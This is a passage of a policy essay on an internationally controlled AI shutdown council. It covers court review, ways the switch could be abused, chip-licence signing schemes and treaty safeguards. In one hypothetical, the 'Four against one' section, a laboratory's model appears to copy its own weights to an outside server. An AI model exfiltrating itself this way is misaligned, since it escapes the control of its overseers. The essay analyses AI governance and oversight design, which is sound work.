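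The company would also want a hearing. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets in Europe. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation that applied the freeze to him, because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a chance to answer it. The court gave the EU three months to correct the fault and left the Security Council's decision in place.

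An AI company could hardly wait seven years for an answer, but a hearing before every shutdown would be too slow in an emergency. Under the federal bill, the company obeys first and appeals within days, an approach that would suit an international order too. A judge could review whether the council had followed its rules, whether the order named the right company, and whether a narrower order would have been enough. If the judge could also reconsider whether the danger was real, one country's court would in effect hold a veto.

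An international tribunal might reduce that risk. In Kadi's case, the court noted that the UN's procedure for removing names gave him no judicial protection. If the shutdown council had independent judges who could see the secret evidence, national courts might be more willing to defer to them.

Courts in rival states would still differ in their independence from government. An American judge might suspend a halt, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese developer would have little hope of overturning an order that Beijing supported. Chinese officials might then fear that their laboratories would stay closed while American ones reopened. The treaty could let China suspend its halt whenever an American court suspended the matching one, but a single American judge could then allow dangerous work to restart in both countries.

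## How the switch could be abused, and the safeguards

A council that legitimately holds the switch could still misuse it. Its members might shut down a rival's AI on a pretext, shield a laboratory of their own, or sell their consent to a restart. Outsiders might forge an order, and the council might start using its power for purposes nobody agreed to. Something similar to each of these abuses has already happened in other shared systems.

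### A coalition stops a rival on a pretext

Countries that are behind in AI gain when the leading country has to stop. If they have enough votes between them, they need only a plausible danger to trigger a shutdown. They could target the leading country without naming it by banning a type of chip or a size of training run that only it uses.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states use shared networks to coerce others. Networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon" effect) or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint" effect). Even a hub built for another purpose can be used this way. Banks built common messaging systems to save time and money, and governments later found that these systems could be used to coerce people.

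Under a licensing system for AI chips, the issuers would learn who owned chips and roughly how heavily each owner used them, and could refuse the next licence.

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, is a chokepoint because most international transfers depend on messages sent through it. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, after the European Union made it illegal to serve them, and reconnected most of them in 2016 under the nuclear deal. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies, even those with no presence in America. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", as Farrell and Newman report. European governments wanted to keep the banks connected, but Swift suspended some of them that November.

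Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to be able to cut others off from financial messaging "so long as they agree". The events of November 2018 suggest that one powerful state can sometimes act without that agreement by threatening the operator. An AI treaty with a sound voting rule could therefore still fail if one member pressured the company running the licence servers. The treaty would need to forbid members from using the chip controls without a vote, and require the servers to be spread across several countries.

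The main protection against a shutdown ordered on a pretext is that the order stops the same activity everywhere, including in the states that voted for it. A coalition gains much less from a false accusation if it has to close its own laboratories on the same day. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft superintelligence treaty whose first article places the same prohibition on "each Party".

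Engineers could also make the control less selective. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, under which a chip runs only if it is close enough to an authorised server. Whoever controls the servers can decide where chips may run but cannot single out one company's chips within a permitted area. This would protect a company from discrimination, but not a country.

### A state protects its own laboratory

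A state with a veto can block a shutdown, but it may find blocking the investigation less embarrassing. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea. By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, although thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed a month later. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN had lost its independent source of evidence about who was breaking them.

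Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but Russia can easily dismiss the findings as those of its opponents. A shutdown treaty would need to keep its technical panel from depending on regular renewal, a problem the WTO's appeal judges also faced.

An obvious safeguard is to take away the accused state's vote, as the chemical weapons treaty does when its council considers blocking an inspection. That works for an order to shut down one laboratory, but every state with a large laboratory has an interest in an order to stop all training above a certain size. Excluding them all would leave the decision to states without large laboratories, and the United States and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty with that rule.

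A milder rule would let the state vote but require it to explain its vote. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council. It debated a veto on North Korea in April 2024 but could not reverse it. Explanations are still useful because a state may have a good reason to object. In September 2026 a single Republican senator's objection stopped a fellow Republican's attempt to fast-track an AI shutdown bill, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Without the objector's reasons, nobody could tell whether such an objection was principled or a favour to a company.

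### A state sells its consent to a restart

Once a halt has begun, a state whose signature is needed to end it can demand payment for signing. Suppose a halt costs four states $1 billion a month each and costs the fifth almost nothing. The fifth could demand up to $4 billion for each month it cut from the halt, and the others would be no worse off for paying.

Russia bargained in this way over Ukrainian grain. Under a July 2022 agreement, Russia let ships carry grain out of Ukrainian ports through the Black Sea. The agreement ran for 120 days at a time, and any party could decline to renew it. In March 2023 Russia agreed to only 60 more days. Among other things, it wanted its state agricultural bank reconnected to Swift. This did not happen, and Russia left the agreement in July. Ukraine then opened a route along its western coast, and its exports recovered over the following months.

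Russia's refusal mattered much less once Ukraine had another route. States under an AI halt would have no alternative unless the treaty provided one, such as a voting threshold for a restart that falls over time. A treaty could also require any state voting against a restart to name the safety condition that remains unmet. Demanding cheaper gas or a trade concession would then breach the treaty, although a state could still invent a safety concern and make its real demand in private.

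A rule against bargaining would also stop states from using this leverage to insist on higher safety standards or a fair share of AI's benefits. Aarne and Petrie think some people might welcome those uses.

### An outsider forges the order

On 25 and 26 August 2023, somebody stopped more than twenty trains in north-west Poland by radio. Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a particular sequence of three tones. The signal carried no proof of who had sent it, so anyone with a cheap transmitter could imitate it.

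To shut down chips that need an operating licence, an attacker would have to block the next licence, because there is no stop signal to imitate. If two of five states must sign each renewal, the attacker would have to disable the signing services of four states until the old licences run out. If four must sign, disabling two services is enough. To keep the chips running against the council's wishes, an attacker would have to steal two states' keys in the first arrangement or four in the second. Requiring fewer signatures therefore makes sabotage harder but unauthorised use easier.

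Drills could trigger a real shutdown by mistake. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. Rehearsals of an AI shutdown should use separate test keys that do not work on real chips, and should include practice in cancelling an order.

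### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded an explanation from Nvidia about the H20, a chip made for Chinese customers to comply with US export controls. The regulator claimed to have learned from unnamed American security experts that the chip could be tracked and disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Chinese officials had some reason to wonder what the US might require next, because Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* describes the original bill, which would have required location tracking and made the Commerce Secretary assess further security mechanisms.

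Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that such controls exist and argues against them in general. The company points out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. It argues that a remote control built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that owners could not remove, would help hackers, and would give foreign customers a reason to distrust American technology. Nvidia compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

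Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it. The cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated the best-known flaw in 1994, when he showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. This illustrates the risk that owners may find a way around a shutdown mechanism better than it illustrates Nvidia's warning about hostile outsiders.

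*The Chip Security Act*, a reply from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends only location checks. The method it favours times a signal sent to a chip to locate it within about 50 miles, and cannot switch the chip off. The group, like Nvidia, rejects kill switches. It states that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes, like the one in Huizenga's amendment, does not explicitly forbid them.

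Nvidia objects mainly to controls that are secret and have a single point of failure. Defenders of a joint switch could reply that a licensing system can avoid both problems. Its design could be published and inspected by every state, so buyers would know about the control in advance. If several states had to sign each licence, no single company or government could use the control alone.

That answers much of Nvidia's case, but several problems remain. One programming mistake could affect every chip with the same design, however many states held keys. Inspectors could also miss a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that rival states design the physical defences together and make one another justify every choice. Owners still could not remove the control,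 because it is designed to prevent that.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone so much leverage over them. The H20 dispute supports this. Chinese officials suspected that the chips contained a switch, and Nvidia denied it but had no easy way to prove it.

### The council widens its scope

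Internet shutdowns are the closest thing to a large AI shutdown that governments already order regularly. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Egypt's government cut off most of the country for five days in January and February 2011, during the protests against President Mubarak. Iraq, Syria and Algeria have cut internet access for a more routine purpose, to prevent cheating during school exams.

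A government that can cut internet access during a war can also do so during exams, because network operators follow the same procedure. AI controls would carry a similar risk. Chip licences introduced to prevent a catastrophe could be used just as well to enforce a trade embargo. People use language models to write and look for information, so a power to stop models is also a power to restrict speech. A council might first act against a model that helped people make weapons, then one that spread "destabilising" falsehoods, and then one that criticised the council's members.

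A temporary stop can also become permanent without anyone plotting it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany took its seven oldest nuclear reactors offline for three months. None of them restarted, and that summer parliament voted to give up nuclear power altogether, a decision many Germans consider right.

India's experience shows the value and the limits of legal safeguards. In August 2019, the government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir. The following January, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. But high-speed mobile service did not return to the whole region until February 2021.

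Aarne and Petrie propose that states commit to using chip controls only to address genuine threats to international security, and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. They would put the controls in specialised AI chips, not in people's phones and laptops. If the chips also had a fallback ruleset that always allowed small-scale work, no council could censor small models everywhere.

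### The safeguards written out

A treaty could turn these lessons into nine rules. The periods below are only examples.

- The council may stop only activities on a closed list, such as training above a set amount of compute or running a model that has attacked outside computers. Adding to the list requires a treaty amendment.
- An order applies on the same day to everyone who carries out the listed activity, including the states that voted for it.
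- The first order expires after 14 days. Later orders expire after six months unless the council renews them on the basis of new evidence.
- Hospitals, power grids, water suppliers and payment systems may keep running models that experts from several blocs have already approved, and must practise working without them.
- Within 48 hours, the council publishes what it has stopped, which item on the list applies, how each state voted, and as much of the evidence as it can safely release.
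- Independent reviewers who can see the secret evidence report within 30 days. They decide whether the order was justified by what the council knew at the time.
- If the order was an honest mistake, a fund to which all members contribute compensates the companies. If it was made in bad faith, the states that voted for it pay.
- No state, company or building holds enough key shares to sign a licence alone, and each state keeps a backup of its share at a second site.
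- The key holders rehearse a shutdown, a cancellation and a restart twice a year.

The exemption for essential services is hard to write because these services depend on other systems that may not be exempt. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected. A hospital with an exempt model could still lose its appointment system if the cloud company hosting that system has shut down.

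### Four against one

Suppose the treaty has five states as key holders and needs four votes to stop an activity. Four of them vote to stop the fifth state's leading laboratory, citing leaked logs in which the laboratory's newest model seems to copy its own weights to an outside server. The fifth state replies that the logs come from a staged safety test and that somebody removed the parts that would show this.

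With the earlier error rates and one real danger in every hundred cases, votes from four states judging honestly and independently would make a real danger more than 99% likely. If there is also a 1% chance, whether or not the danger is real, that the four have agreed to stop a competitor whatever the evidence, that probability falls to about 30%. Even a small chance of collusion lowers it this much because four states would so rarely make the same honest mistake at once.

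The table shows how each safeguard would work if the fifth state was innocent and if its model really was escaping.

| Safeguard | If the charge is a pretext | If the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow written scope | Little help, since copying weights would probably be on the list | Delays action only if the danger is not on the list |
| Equal effect | Makes the four pay for their accusation | May make them reluctant to vote |
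| Automatic expiry | Limits the first stop to 14 days | Could end the stop too soon |
| Protected services | Spares the public much of the harm | May leave some copies of the model running |
| Published reasons | Let outsiders test the charge | May expose a source inside the laboratory |
| Review afterwards | Could clear the laboratory within a month | No delay to the first stop |
| Compensation | Repays the company and deters a second attempt | May deter poorer states from voting |
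| Keys in several places | No help, since the four votes are genuine | Slightly slows the signing |
| Rehearsals | Little help, except with a quick restart | Speed up the stop |

Equal effect does the most to prevent the abuse. If it made collusion ten times rarer, the probability that the four were right would rise from about 30% to about 80%. But the four would also lose more by voting honestly, because they would have to close their own laboratories to stop the fifth.

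States might try to stop a rival's laboratory without stopping their own by writing the rule narrowly. If the rival's laboratory is the only one training models above a certain size, a ban above that size applies to everyone on paper but stops only that laboratory. States could reduce this problem by setting the limits before anyone knows which laboratory will reach them first, but they could not eliminate it, because a limit that lets smaller projects continue always affects the leader most.

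Expiry causes the most trouble when the danger is real. The fifth state will vote against every renewal, so the other four must all vote in favour. If each recognises the continuing danger with probability 0.95, a renewal passes 81% of the time. The halt then has a 66% chance of surviving the year with two renewals, but only a 9% chance with monthly renewals. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since a state that recognises a danger one month will usually recognise it the next.

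The four states could afford to compensate the laboratory for a short shutdown. If it earns $100 million a day, it would lose $1.4 billion in fourteen days, and each state would pay $350 million. A year's shutdown would cost about $36 billion, which few governments would risk on disputed evidence. A common fund to pay for honest mistakes would help, but the reviewers would then have to judge whether the four states acted honestly.

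The reviewers may also be unable to decide whether the logs are genuine, especially if the fifth state refuses to open its laboratory. The treaty could let them treat a refusal as evidence against that state. If the state cooperates and the evidence is still unclear, the fairest rule is probably to give the benefit of the doubt to the four states for the first 14 days and to the laboratory after that. That rule would let some dangerous models run again. None of the listed safeguards avoids this, because the evidence is lacking, and none can stop four states that are willing to break the treaty together.

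### Would a global off switch lead to tyranny?

Some critics think no safeguards would be enough. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". The essay counts such a tyranny as an existential risk, so a pause meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another.

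Critics warn of two kinds of abuse. Inspectors would need the power to find out where chips are and what people do with them, and each government could turn that power on its own citizens. Whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would also decide who could use one of the world's most powerful technologies.

MIRI answers that a race would be worse. Barnett and Scher count lasting authoritarian rule, which they call "lock-in", among the catastrophes they want to avoid. They rate the risk as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide, and as medium under an off switch and a halt. A halt that binds everyone alike would prevent any state from gaining a technology that nobody else could match, as the winner of a race would.

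This is a good argument against a race, but it does not show that a halt is safe. Barnett and Scher also give a medium rating to today's light regulation and to a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, so by their own estimate a halt is no better than today's arrangements on this risk. They would add that today's arrangements are unlikely to last, because governments will take more control as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies. The ratings are also the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt.

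Surveillance is a greater concern with some designs than others. Aarne and Petrie point out that devices which only verify what a chip has done give governments no new power to restrict anyone. The owner always knows what the device is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. They also think that governments convinced of the danger would impose some oversight anyway, and that jointly controlled chips could make it more open and less intrusive. These arguments are less reassuring in a country where refusing an official's demand leads to prison. There, a treaty could give the government a respectable reason to register every large computer.

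A state that can only stop AI has much less power than one that alone possesses advanced AI, because it can deny others the technology but does not gain it. The danger is a state that enforces the halt on everyone else while secretly continuing its own research. That state would win the race while its rivals' chips were switched off, which is worse than the race MIRI fears. MIRI's answer therefore depends on inspectors being able to enter the laboratories of the states that run the halt.
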